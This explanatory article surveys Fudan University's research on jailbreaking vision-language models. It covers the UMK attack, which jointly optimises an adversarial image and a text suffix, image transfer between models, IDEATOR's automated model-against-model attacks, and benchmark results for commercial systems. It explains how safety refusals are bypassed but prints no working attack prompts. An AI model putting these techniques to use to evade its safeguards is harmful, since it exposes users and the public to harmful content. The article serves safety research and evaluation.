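# Yu-Gang Jiang and Fudan University's research on jailbreaking vision-language models

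## Vision-language models, their safety training and the Fudan group

Yu-Gang Jiang is a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai. He is the last-named author of a series of papers, beginning in 2024, about vision-language models (VLMs), which are AI systems that take in images and text and answer in text. Some researchers call them large vision-language models (LVLMs). Developers train these systems to refuse harmful requests. The papers study how an attacker can get around that training with specially made images, text or both, and how a developer might prevent it.

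### The parts of a vision-language model

Most VLMs start from an existing language model. Software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The language model can't read pixels, so builders usually add an image encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into vectors, and a connecting module that puts those vectors into a form the language model can use. *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes this design.

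MiniGPT-4 has a simple design and is the main target in the Fudan group's first attack paper. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built it to test their suspicion that GPT-4, whose design OpenAI had not disclosed, owed its skill with pictures to the strength of its language model. They connected an existing image encoder and Q-Former to Vicuna, an open chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. The Q-Former is a small network that condenses the encoder's output into a small, fixed number of vectors. They added a single linear layer between the Q-Former and Vicuna, and trained only that layer.

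In symbols, let *x* be the image and *E(x)* the output of the encoder and Q-Former together. The linear layer computes

*z = W·E(x) + b*

and training changes only *W* and *b*. Vicuna receives *z* alongside the vectors for the user's words. From there it does what a language model always does, which is to assign a probability to every possible next token, given *z* and all the text so far, and write its answer one token at a time. There is no separate channel for pictures. An image amounts to a few extra "words" in the prompt, except that these words need not match anything in the vocabulary.

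Training had two stages. The first used about 5 million captioned images and took ten hours on four graphics processors. The resulting model could describe much of what was in a picture, but it repeated itself and wrote in fragments. For the second stage, Zhu and colleagues had the model describe 5,000 images, cleaned up the descriptions with ChatGPT and by hand, and kept about 3,500. Seven minutes of further training on these fixed most of the problems. They then tested the model on 100 images, asking it to explain a meme or to write a recipe, an advertisement or a poem. Human raters judged that it met the request 65 times, compared with 5 for BLIP-2, an earlier model with the same vision parts and a weaker language model.

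### Why safety training may not cover images

Zhu and colleagues use "alignment" to mean matching image vectors to the language model. Safety alignment means training a model to refuse harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. Neither stage of MiniGPT-4's training had that purpose. The data consisted of captions and descriptions, and the second-stage instructions were variants of "describe this image in detail". Any tendency MiniGPT-4 has to refuse harmful requests must therefore come from Vicuna, a text-only model whose weights did not change when image input was added.

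Safety training on text teaches the model to refuse harmful requests written as sequences of real tokens, and others like them. An image can produce vectors that no sequence of tokens would, so the refusals may not carry over. They may well carry over for an ordinary photograph, because caption training pulls its vectors towards the meaning of a sensible description, but an attacker can use other kinds of images.

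Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, trace part of the problem to the encoders. Developers often pretrain these on images alone, and the encoders share a well-known weakness of image classifiers: pixel changes too small for a person to see can produce badly wrong output. The survey also points to the shared space where the model combines image and text information. An attacker who understands how that space is laid out can craft an input whose combined representation falls in a region the model handles wrongly.

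This argument gives reason to expect gaps, but it doesn't show how large they are in any given model. It applies most directly to models like MiniGPT-4, whose builders attached vision to a finished chat model. Including images in safety training makes refusals more likely to extend to image inputs, but only tests can show by how much.

### What counts as a successful attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful content that its safety alignment should have made it refuse. Some jailbreaks are just clever wording. For those that an attacker computes, Jain and colleagues write the aim as an optimisation problem:

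maximise *P(harmful content in F(X + δ))*, subject to *‖δ‖ ≤ ε*

Here *F* is the model, *X* is the original input and *δ* is the attacker's change to it. The cap *ε* limits the size of the change, often so that a person viewing the image won't notice it. An attacker who doesn't care about being noticed can drop the cap.

How an attacker solves this depends on their access to the model. In white-box work, the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients. The gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to make the harmful answer more likely. The attacker changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, brings the image back within the cap if it has gone outside, and repeats. This is called projected gradient descent, and it is the standard method for attacks on images.

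In black-box work the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, as an ordinary customer of a commercial model does. The attacker can either send the model many inputs and learn from its answers, or build the attack on an open model and try it on the closed one. When an attack succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on, this is called transfer. Of the 65 studies whose experiments Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assumed black-box access and 16 white-box, with the rest in between or mixed. Images or video featured in 58 of the 65.

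A universal attack is one fixed input that works when added to many different harmful requests. Once someone has made one, anybody with a copy can use it without the skill and hardware needed to compute a new attack for each request.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the model gives harmful content. A lower ASR means a safer model. Suppose a tester sends 50 harmful requests to model A. Without an attack, 4 of them draw harmful content, an ASR of 8%. With the same adversarial image attached to every request, 31 do, an ASR of 62%. The image raises the ASR by 54 percentage points, and because it works on many different requests, the attack is fairly universal. The attack barely transfers to model B, which was not used to make the image. Model B gives 5 harmful answers with the image and 3 without it, so its ASR rises from 6% to 10%.

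The ASR depends on how the tester counts successes. Suppose the tester drew three answers per request from model A, and the 31 successes are the requests for which at least one answer was harmful. If 60 of the 150 answers were harmful, the same experiment gives an ASR of 62% counted by requests and 40% counted by answers. The ASR also depends on who decides what is harmful. A model sometimes agrees to a request but then writes something harmless, and a judge that checks only for refusals will count that as a successful attack. Two papers' ASRs are comparable only if both used the same way of counting and judging answers, and often they did not.

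### Attacks before mid-2024

By the time of the Fudan group's first paper on the subject, researchers had several ways of attacking VLMs through images. Some needed no gradients. Gong and colleagues, for example, turned harmful text into an image for the model to read. Carlini and colleagues used a white-box attack. They chose the opening of a toxic answer in advance, then adjusted an image's pixels to make the model more likely to produce that opening.

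Qi and colleagues wanted one image that would work for many requests. They gathered 66 hateful or otherwise harmful sentences and optimised an image, without accompanying text, to make the model more likely to write similar sentences. They didn't name the method, so Wang and colleagues called it the Visual Adversarial Jailbreak Method (VAJM), the name used in the Fudan papers.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a text-only attack on language models. It adds a suffix to a harmful request and searches for the suffix wording that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. It uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, then tests them. The paper that introduced GCG also supplied AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions that much later work, including the Fudan group's, uses for testing.

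Wang and colleagues describe a prevailing consensus that text attacks could not get through the defences of a well-aligned VLM, because text is discrete and has fewer dimensions than an image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, and an attacker can shift each of them very slightly in whatever direction helps. A suffix of 20 tokens has only 20 positions, and the attacker can change each one only by swapping a whole token for another, so the small-step method that works on pixels has no direct equivalent.

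That reasoning concerns how hard a harmful suffix is to find and leaves open whether one exists. GCG had already made the search workable on language models, and every VLM of this design contains a language model, so the consensus was probably weaker than it seemed.

Wang and colleagues also saw a weakness in each of the two universal methods. VAJM's image made answers more toxic but made the model worse at following the user's instructions, so it might produce abuse that had little to do with the request. GCG aims to make the model agree to help, but a model that has agreed can still write something harmless. Their own attack, the Universal Master Key (UMK), combines the two aims and optimises an image and a text suffix together.

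### Jiang and his co-authors

Jiang received his doctorate from City University of Hong Kong in 2010 and has been a professor of computer science at Fudan since 2011, according to his staff page, Fudan University's *姜育刚 JIANG, Yugang*. He headed the School of Computer Science from 2018 to 2021, became a vice president of the university in December 2023, and since 2025 has also been dean of its College of Intelligent Robotics and Advanced Manufacturing. The page lists his fields as multimedia information processing, computer vision and "trustworthy general artificial intelligence", and the jailbreak papers combine the last two.

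Xingjun Ma, an associate professor at Fudan who works on the security and robustness of AI, is a corresponding author on the papers, one of the contacts for readers' questions. Ruofan Wang is the first author of both attack papers.

The UMK paper came first, appearing at the ACM Multimedia conference in Melbourne in 2024. Its other authors were Hanxu Zhou of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Chuanjun Ji of the company DataGrand, and Guangnan Ye of Fudan, who was co-corresponding author with Ma. Wang also led the work on IDEATOR, a black-box method in which one VLM writes test cases against another. The group also developed a defense, BlueSuffix, which cleans the image and text before they reach the model and adds a protective suffix.

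*Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, February 2025) is a much broader work, surveying attacks and defences for large models, including language models, VLMs, image generators and agents. The survey has 48 authors from many institutions, with Ma first and Jiang last, and its April 2026 revision lists 706 papers. The open problems it identifies include the need for more comprehensive safety evaluations and for defences that scale. The group issued a safety report on commercial models in January 2026.

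The last author on a computer science paper is often a senior researcher who runs or supports the lab. Readers can't tell from this position who had the idea, ran the experiments or wrote a given sentence, and they can infer very little from it on a paper with 48 authors. The papers are evidence of what the group did and found, but they don't establish Jiang's personal views on how dangerous these models are or what anyone should do about it.

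*从云端走向终端，这项获奖成果让AI更“懂”你* (2026), a news article from Shanghai's Yangpu district (上海杨浦), quotes Jiang on another part of his work, a prize-winning project to run multimodal models directly on phones, cameras and robots. He discusses the limited computing power of such devices and the patience that basic research takes. The news page of FVL, Fudan's vision and learning lab, lists his article "Firmly Seize the Initiative in AI Governance" in the Chinese newspaper *Study Times* on 31 December 2025.

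## The white-box experiment on an open model

### Why UMK has two objectives

Wang and colleagues built UMK to fix the weaknesses they saw in VAJM and GCG, and their paper gives an example of each. When MiniGPT-4 was given a VAJM image and asked for a computer virus, it wrote a rant about humans as carriers of the virus and included no code. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also built an image-only version of GCG, which optimises an image instead of a text suffix to make the model agree. When asked for a message promoting suicide, the model attacked this way began as if it would comply, then told the reader that there was hope and that people cared.

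Both failures make sense given what each attack optimises for. VAJM computes its image without any user text, so the process doesn't reward following a request. GCG rewards only the opening words of agreement, and the model's safety training still affects the rest of the response.

UMK therefore pursues the two aims in turn. The attacker first looks for the image that, given to the model without text, makes it most likely to write a set of hateful or otherwise harmful sentences. The attacker then adds a text suffix and adjusts it together with that image to make the model as likely as possible to begin its answer by agreeing to a harmful request and restating it. Both stages sum the log-likelihoods over many examples, which is why one image and one suffix can work on many requests.

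The two stages are meant to make the model accept the task while it is already inclined to write harmful text. But the second stage keeps changing the image and no longer rewards toxic text, so the effect of the first stage could fade.

### Results on MiniGPT-4

The target was MiniGPT-4 built on the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. Wang and colleagues took 100 AdvBench requests that they had not used in the optimisation, attached the same image and suffix to each, and read the answers themselves. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was harmful, relevant and useful. They don't report how many people judged the answers or whether the judges knew which attack had produced each one.

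With no attack, 37% of the requests drew harmful content. GCG's text suffix raised this to 50%, VAJM's image to 64% and the image-only GCG to 83%. UMK reached 96% on these new requests, compared with 100% on the requests used to optimise it. However, AdvBench requests are much alike, so this is a fairly easy test of universality. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed duplicates from the set before using it in *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*.

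A second test, further from the training material, used 40 harmful instructions that Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) had written by hand for *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced VAJM. The instructions covered four categories: identity attacks, disinformation, violence or crime, and hostility to humanity as a whole ("X-risk"). Wang and colleagues sampled five answers to each. UMK had the highest ASR in the first three categories, at 88%, 96% and 99%, but VAJM led in X-risk, with 60% to UMK's 47%.

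Wang and colleagues attribute the X-risk result to the wording of the instructions, most of which are questions, whereas the requests used to optimise UMK were commands. But the difference may be too small to need an explanation. The published percentages fit a total of 40 instructions only if the four categories hold 13, 9, 15 and 3, with X-risk the smallest. The figures from Qi and colleagues, who drew ten answers per instruction, fit the same split. VAJM's lead on X-risk is therefore 9 harmful answers to UMK's 7, out of 15 each, on three instructions.

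The category sizes also make it possible to pool the results, which the paper doesn't do. The last column of the table below gives the pooled figure, the share of all 200 answers that were harmful. The middle column comes from *IDEATOR* (2024), the group's later paper on black-box testing, which reran the AdvBench comparison.

| Attack | AdvBench, 2024 paper | AdvBench, re-run | 40 instructions, pooled |
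|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 35% | 46% |
| GCG (text suffix) | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| VAJM (image) | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Image-only GCG | 83% | 85% | 68% |
| UMK (image and suffix) | 96% | 94% | 91% |

Of the two image attacks, the image-only GCG does better on AdvBench, which supplied its training requests, while VAJM does better on the 40 instructions, many of which ask for the kind of hateful text it was optimised to produce. UMK does best on both tests, which is good evidence for combining the objectives.

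No figure changed by more than 4 points in the re-run, so the original AdvBench result is unlikely to be a fluke. The re-run isn't an independent replication, though, because the same group tested the same model on the same benchmark. For the 40 instructions, *IDEATOR* repeats the 2024 figures exactly, so those results come from one experiment.

### Which parts of the attack mattered

UMK differs from the image-only GCG in two ways: it has a first stage that optimises for toxic text, and it adds a text suffix. Wang and colleagues tested each change without the other. Together with the main results, that gives all four combinations, here as ASRs on the 100 AdvBench requests:

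| | Agreement only | Toxic text, then agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 83% | 89% |
| Image and text suffix | 92% | 96% |

(The paper's prose gives 88% where its table has 89%. The same passage puts the gain over the image-only GCG at 6 points, which fits 89%.)

With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval is about 90% to 98% for UMK's 96% and about 74% to 89% for the image-only GCG's 83%. These intervals don't overlap, so UMK almost certainly beats the image-only GCG on requests like these. The interval for 92% is about 85% to 96%, which overlaps substantially with UMK's.

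Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially if both attacks were tested on the same requests. But even in the case most favourable to UMK, the evidence for a difference is weak. UMK failed on 4 requests and the version without the toxic stage failed on 8. If UMK's 4 failures were all among those 8, the two attacks would differ on 4 requests, all in UMK's favour, and chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight.

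Pooling the results across the table gives a little more statistical power. Adding the text suffix cuts the failures from 28 in 200 to 12 in 200, and adding the toxic stage cuts them from 25 to 15. This comparison is rough because each request appears more than once, but it suggests that the suffix probably helps, while it remains unclear whether the toxic stage does. The paper reports only one figure per version, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary if each attack were optimised again from a different starting point.

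Wang and colleagues tested whether the suffix helped because it was text or only because it gave the attacker more input to control. They replaced it with a second adversarial image, which takes up more of the model's input than the suffix does. On the 40 instructions, this two-image attack did worse than UMK in every category, with a pooled ASR of about 74% compared with 91%. Under the two-image attack, the model often agreed twice, or agreed and then stopped.

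They suggest that two images pushing the model to agree drowned out the request. They also point out that developers usually train VLMs on one image paired with text, so using two images may simply degrade the model. If so, the control is weak evidence about text as such, though it does show that giving the attacker more input to optimise isn't enough.

In the last experiment, the researchers tested for toxicity by giving MiniGPT-4 UMK's image, without its suffix, and 1,225 sentence openings chosen because they tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, detected at least one of six toxic attributes in 34.31% of outputs without an attack and 76.98% with the image. The share rose from 28.62% to 68.70% when measured with Detoxify, a second classifier.

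Wang and colleagues take this as support for their two objectives, but the breakdown by type of toxicity fits that reading less well. VAJM's image is in effect UMK's image at the end of its first stage, because both come from the same harmful sentences and the same objective. On Perspective API, 18% of outputs with VAJM's image contained identity attacks, compared with 7% for UMK's. Severe toxicity was 7.7% for VAJM and 1.7% for UMK, barely above the 1.2% without an attack. Profanity, by contrast, rose from 43% to 63%. The image-only GCG, which never optimised for hateful sentences, reached 72% on the overall measure. The second stage seems to have removed much of the toxicity that the first had put in and added a milder kind.

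Continuing a toxic sentence is also a different task from complying with a harmful request. In *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that two other open VLMs, shown an ordinary image, continued the most toxic openings harmfully about 20% of the time and the mildest almost never. They argue that images optimised towards toxic text mostly amplify toxicity already in the prompt. They classify 71.4% of the prompts in this benchmark as explicitly toxic, compared with 1.5% in AdvBench. Their criticism applies to the toxicity test, not to UMK's 96% on AdvBench.

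### What the experiment showed about alignment

A 37% ASR with no attack means that MiniGPT-4 was weakly aligned to begin with. For *IDEATOR*, the group measured no-attack rates of only 7% to 16% on three other VLMs, including 12% on InstructBLIP, which also uses Vicuna. Ying and colleagues got rates below 9% in most of their categories even for a version of MiniGPT-4 with a smaller Vicuna, but they used different requests and a different way of judging.

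Without an attack, MiniGPT-4 gave no harmful content for 63 of the 100 requests. UMK failed on only 4 requests in total, so it must have succeeded on at least 59 of those 63. The attack therefore overcame almost all of the model's safety behaviour, and the weak baseline alone doesn't explain the result.

The 2024 paper tested UMK only on MiniGPT-4, so it didn't show whether the attack would work on a better-defended model. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), Cui, Li and colleagues, including Xingjun Ma, ran UMK as a white-box attack on Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer open model from Alibaba. The ASR rose from 0.4% without an attack to 70% on AdvBench, and from 18% to 98% on SafeBench, another set of harmful requests. An AI judge scored these answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with the 2024 ones, but UMK clearly works on more than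 MiniGPT-4.

The experiment provides weaker evidence that text attacks work on their own. Wang and colleagues set out to challenge the view that these attacks fail on well-aligned VLMs, but GCG's suffix alone raised the ASR only from 37% to 50%, and from 46% to 52% on the 40 instructions. Text seems to matter mainly as an addition to an adversarial image, so a developer who tests images and text separately would underestimate what an attacker can do with both.

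The 2024 experiment shows that refusals learned from text gave very little protection against someone with access to the weights and control of both the image and text inputs. It cannot show how well safety training works when it includes images, because MiniGPT-4 had no such training.

Wang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to attack VLMs with image and text together. This is true only in a narrow sense, because Jain and colleagues describe work from 2023 that paired adversarial images with generic text prompts, although the attacker optimised only the image. Wang and colleagues also cite a concurrent paper by Niu and others that used UMK's second objective on images alone.

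The closest rival attack, by Ying and colleagues, appeared in June 2024, a month after UMK. They optimise an image to make the model respond positively to any request, then keep it fixed while a language model rewrites each harmful request until it succeeds. On the smaller MiniGPT-4, this raised the ASR for illegal activity from 2% to 59%. UMK optimises the image and text together and uses the same pair for every request, and the claim that it was the first to do so seems fair. Given how close the dates are, who was first matters less than the fact that two groups separately found the combination stronger than an image alone.

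### Whether optimised images transfer between models

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training without a white-box attack, for example by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. The danger of such an attack therefore depends largely on whether it transfers to closed models.

Wang and colleagues concede that UMK transfers poorly to other models, but give no figures. They attribute this to differences in architecture, weights and the way models split text into tokens. UMK's image and suffix look close to gibberish, and different models may process them differently.

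Cui and colleagues later built UMK on Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on five other open models. Its average ASR on SafeBench was 20%, compared with 41% for the same requests with no attack. On AdvBench it was about 5%, compared with 6%. On average, then, UMK did not make these models more likely to give harmful answers. The rate may have fallen on SafeBench because the gibberish interfered with the request.

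The wider debate is about whether images transfer between models. In 2023, Qi and colleagues had reported some transfer among three models. An image made on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic continuations from 34% to 58% on InstructBLIP, and from 9% to 18% on LLaVA, a VLM built on a more strongly aligned language model. But these results came from the same toxicity test, and for each pair of models they reported the strongest of several images.

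*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open VLMs for transfer of full jailbreaks, meaning those that produce answers both harmful and useful. Every image worked on the model it was optimised against, but almost none worked on any other, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on the rest.

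They found that an image made to attack one model worked on another only when the two were very similar. When two models had started from identical weights and one had then trained on extra data, an image made on the first raised the second's score for harmful, useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacking eight very similar models together raised the target's score close to the maximum, unless its developers had trained the connecting module in a separate first stage. The way a model passes image information to its language model therefore seems to matter a lot for whether the attack transfers.

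Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images offer too much freedom. A short text suffix has at most around 10¹⁰⁰ possible values, while one of their images has about 10 to the power of 2 million. Many of these images will break a given model for reasons peculiar to it, and nothing in the optimisation favours images that would also break other models. This fits their finding that breaking eight models took no more steps than breaking one. The explanation also led them to predict that constraining the image might produce transfer. They noted that they had not shown transferable attacks to be impossible.

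*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a different explanation. All these language models learned from text, but an image reaches them as a change to their internal activations, which differ from model to model. Consistent with this, text suffixes optimised on two VLMs transferred to others in the same family of models, where images had not, and there was some sign that transfer was stronger between VLMs that shared a language model. UMK also contains a suffix, but Wang and colleagues optimised it on a single model and alongside an image, which may be why it did not help UMK transfer.

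More recent work has made jailbreak images transfer between models. Kim and colleagues made an image using InstructBLIP and tested it on MiniGPT-4 with AdvBench requests. It reached an ASR of 61%, compared with 48% for an image of the older kind. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 share a language model and have similar image encoders, and MiniGPT-4 often gives harmful answers without any attack. On LLaVA, the new image reached only 15%, compared with 13% for the older kind.

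Cui and colleagues got a stronger result by restricting the kinds of pattern the image could contain and rewarding answers with the right meaning instead of exact words. An image made on one model had an average success rate of 52% on AdvBench across five other open models, compared with 6% without an attack. Some of that came from the wording they used alongside the image. On four of the models, the wording alone gave 25%, and adding the image raised it to 58%. The image's effect is still large, which supports the prediction about constraints. The failures of 2024 now look like a limit of the usual way of optimising images, which UMK also uses, rather than a general protection in VLMs.

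The new attack was less effective on closed models. Its success rate averaged 32% on three small commercial models, compared with 20% with no attack and 15% with UMK. Judging from the percentages, the test probably used about 50 requests per model, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

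## Black-box tests of commercial models

Images optimised on open models rarely work well on closed ones. *IDEATOR* instead uses a second VLM to write test cases and revise them based on the target's responses. This requires neither gradients nor an optimised image.

### How one model tests another

The attacking VLM starts from a harmful goal. It writes some text and an image description, which an image generator turns into a picture. The target responds to the text and picture together. The attacking model then reads the response, reasons about why the attempt fell short and writes a new pair. It receives the exchange so far, while the target receives each pair without any history. IDEATOR runs several such chains for each goal, so it tries different approaches as well as refining each one.

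The attacker model needs no special training, but well-aligned models tend to refuse to write attacks, and permissive ones are often less capable. In the main experiment, the group used MiniGPT-4 as both attacker and target.

IDEATOR succeeded on 94 of 100 AdvBench requests, averaging 5.34 queries per successful attack. The group judged the answers by hand, as it had for UMK. UMK also scored 94% in this comparison, but it used one fixed input for every request, whereas IDEATOR could make several attempts at each request and succeeded if any of them worked.

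With a single try, IDEATOR succeeded on 45% of requests, compared with 35% for the plain requests alone. Most of the rise to 94% seems to come from having more tries. Three unrelated tries succeeded on 64% of requests, and one try revised twice succeeded on 68%. Five unrelated tries reached 78%, while three tries each revised once, six in all, reached 76%. These gaps are small for a test of 100 requests, and there is little sign that revising a try works better than starting a new one. The group didn't report how often the plain requests would succeed if repeated.

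The group also tested the image and text attacks separately. Image attacks alone succeeded 85% of the time, text attacks alone 86%, and both together 94%. The group calls images generally less effective than text, but the difference is only one request in 100. The gain from combining them is larger, though it could still be partly chance. The two attacks also failed on different topics, which would explain why using both helps. The target more often refused text attacks about crime, while image attacks did worse on hate speech and self-harm.

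IDEATOR's cases transferred much better than optimised images usually do. The group sent cases made on MiniGPT-4, unchanged, to three other open models. The ASR was 82% on LLaVA, 88% on InstructBLIP and 75% on Chameleon, a Meta model with a very different design. Without an attack, none of the three had exceeded 16%. The cases probably transfer well because they are ordinary pictures and readable sentences that work through their meaning, which exposes any model that can understand them.

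### VLJailbreakBench

Because the cases work across models and are generated automatically, the group could collect them into a fixed test for any model. For VLJailbreakBench, Google's Gemini first wrote 20 harmful queries for each of 46 subcategories across 12 topics. Two other models screened out the harmless ones, leaving 916 of the 920.

The group then built two sets of image-text cases from the same queries. For the base set, it used MiniGPT-4 to write cases against LLaVA-1.5 and kept one successful case per query. For the harder challenge set, it used Gemini models to write cases against OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and aimed to keep three per query.

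Four cases for each of 916 queries would make 3,664, ten more than the stated total of 3,654. The paper's breakdown by subcategory has 916 base cases and 2,738 challenge cases, so the missing ten are challenge cases. Some queries may never have produced three successes, but that can't fully explain the counts, because some subcategories have more than three challenge cases for every base case.

In February 2025 the group ran both sets on 11 models, with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking judging the answers. The table gives the ASRs.

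| Model | Base set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.09% | 19.65% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 7.97% | 47.95% |
| GPT-4o | 8.52% | 46.31% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.85% | 72.21% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 14.85% | 50.22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20.63% | 71.44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.53% | 64.94% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 29.07% | 68.70% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 33.77% | 55.25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 35.04% | 71.40% |
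| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.38% | 66.84% |

The developers have since replaced the commercial models in the table, but the figures show how much a safety score depended on who wrote the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful content in 10 of the 916 base cases and 538 of the 2,738 challenge cases (19.65%). The group describes the second rate as about one in six, but it is closer to one in five. A developer who had run only the base set would have thought GPT-4o fairly safe, and the group is right that such weak tests give false reassurance.

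### Selection and judging

The challenge set has the opposite problem, because its cases were chosen for having already worked on GPT-4o Mini. That model's 72% doesn't estimate how often such attacks succeed in general. Llama 3.2 11B had the same ASR as GPT-4o Mini on the base set, but was 22 points lower on the challenge set. Selection is the obvious explanation for much of that gap, though some of it may reflect real differences between the models. GPT-4o's 46% could be inflated too, because GPT-4o comes from the same developer as GPT-4o Mini and may share some of its weaknesses.

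Only 72% of the cases succeeded again on GPT-4o Mini, though all of them had succeeded on it once. Models sample their answers at random, so some cases probably got into the set by chance. The judge may also have been stricter the second time, or OpenAI may have updated the model. Whatever the reason, one success is weak evidence that a case works reliably.

Another difficulty is that Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking helped write the challenge cases, took the test itself and graded every model's answers, including its own. It could have scored answers that resembled its own too leniently, or too readily rated replies to cases it had designed as harmful. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, and the group gives no comparison with human judgements for this part of the work. Some of the printed examples are mild enough that a harmless answer is possible, so the results depend heavily on the judge's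 ratings.

Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over the other models is clear. It had the lowest ASR in all 12 topics on the challenge set, usually by a wide margin. Differences of a few points between the other models mean much less.

### The January 2026 safety report

The group returned to commercial models in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2…* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also covers text and image generation. They ran the vision-language tests on five of the report's models. The results are safe rates, the share of answers that Qwen3Guard classified as safe, so higher is better. Qwen3Guard is an open safety classifier from Alibaba, which also makes Qwen3-VL.

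The ordinary tests used 4,852 prompts from four benchmarks. These prompts contain undisguised harmful requests, though the harm can be subtle. It may lie in a meme's cultural meaning or appear only when the model combines several images. The attack tests used 8,138 prompts from three other benchmarks: VLJailbreakBench's challenge set; JailbreakV-28K, which adapts jailbreaks first written for text-only models; and MM-SafetyBench, the largest, which pairs requests with related images.

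Ma and colleagues used only attacks fixed in advance. They left out attacks that adapt to the target model's answers, such as IDEATOR run live, because generating the images takes too long and gives unstable results.

| Model | Ordinary benchmarks | Under attack | VLJailbreakBench challenge set alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.14% | 97.24% | 98.54% |
| Qwen3-VL | 83.32% | 78.89% | 60.57% |
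| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.53% | 75.44% | 61.61% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.97% | 68.34% | 45.65% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 72.04% | 58.68% | 41.72% |

(Grok's three attack scores actually average 69.00%. The other averages are correct.)

In the text tests, every model lost at least 20 points under attack, and GPT-5.2 dropped from 92% to 54%. In the vision-language tests, GPT-5.2's average rose by 5 points under attack and Grok 4.1 Fast's was unchanged. Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro fell by 4 and 7 points, and only Doubao 1.8 fell by more than 10. The abstract states that both kinds of test show vulnerability under attack, "with all models degrading substantially", which does not match the vision-language averages. On the project page, Ma and colleagues exempt GPT-5.2 and describe a sharp decline in the others, which is accurate for the challenge set but not for the averages.

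A model can score higher "under attack" because the two columns use different prompts. The ordinary column includes the hard subset of one benchmark, while the attack column includes MM-SafetyBench, on which even Doubao 1.8 was safe 79% of the time. The difference between the columns therefore reflects both the effect of the attacks and the difficulty of the requests. Isolating the effect of an attack would require sending the same requests with and without it. Ma and colleagues take Grok's similar scores in the two columns as a sign of shallow safeguards that attacks barely affect, but the change of prompts could produce the same result.

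The averages also give each benchmark equal weight, so the 360 prompts from JailbreakV-28K count as much as the 5,040 from MM-SafetyBench. If every prompt counted equally, Gemini 3 Pro would be slightly ahead of Qwen3-VL on ordinary prompts, and the two would tie at about 80% under attack. GPT-5.2 would still lead, and Doubao would still be last under attack.

### Fixed cases and live attacks

GPT-5.2's score of 98.54% on the challenge set means an ASR of about 1.5% on cases that had succeeded against GPT-4o almost half the time a year earlier. The two tests used different judges, but that can't explain so large a gap. OpenAI's models had become much better at resisting these cases. It's less clear how much better they had become at resisting new ones, because the benchmark had been public for some time and developers train against known kinds of attack even when they don't use the exact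 prompts.

Ma and colleagues think it "reasonable to expect strong safety even under query-based attacks" from GPT-5.2, but a study from the same month gives reason for doubt. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran IDEATOR live against newer models, using a different set of harmful requests and GPT-4o Mini as judge. The ASR was 31.5% for GPT-5.2 and 17% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but 80% for Gemini 3 Pro and 94.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2 did much better than its predecessor GPT-5.1 (73%), though its ASR was still far above 1.5%.

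Part of that gap comes from the different requests and judge, and from IDEATOR having several tries at each request, though a real attacker also gets several tries. Developers can use the fixed set to check whether old attacks still work, while the live test is closer to what a determined person could achieve. In the same study, the approach behind MM-SafetyBench succeeded on only 1.5% of requests to GPT-5.2, so including that benchmark probably made the models look safer in the January attack scores.

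GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable to EvoSynth, an attack that also works on text-only models, than to image attacks. EvoSynth succeeded on 99% of the requests. *OpenRT* shares four authors with *IDEATOR*, so it isn't an independent test of the group's method.

### Independent benchmarks

In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models with existing black-box attacks. An attack called MML had an attack success rate of 15% on GPT-5 and 8% on Claude Sonnet 4, but about 50% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus. Ranjie Duan worked on both this paper and the January report, so the two are not completely separate.

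Their scoring was unusually strict. An answer counted only if it was harmful, did what the user asked and was fairly detailed. With that rule and a different set of requests, UMK's ASR on MiniGPT-4 was 37%, compared with 96% in the UMK paper.

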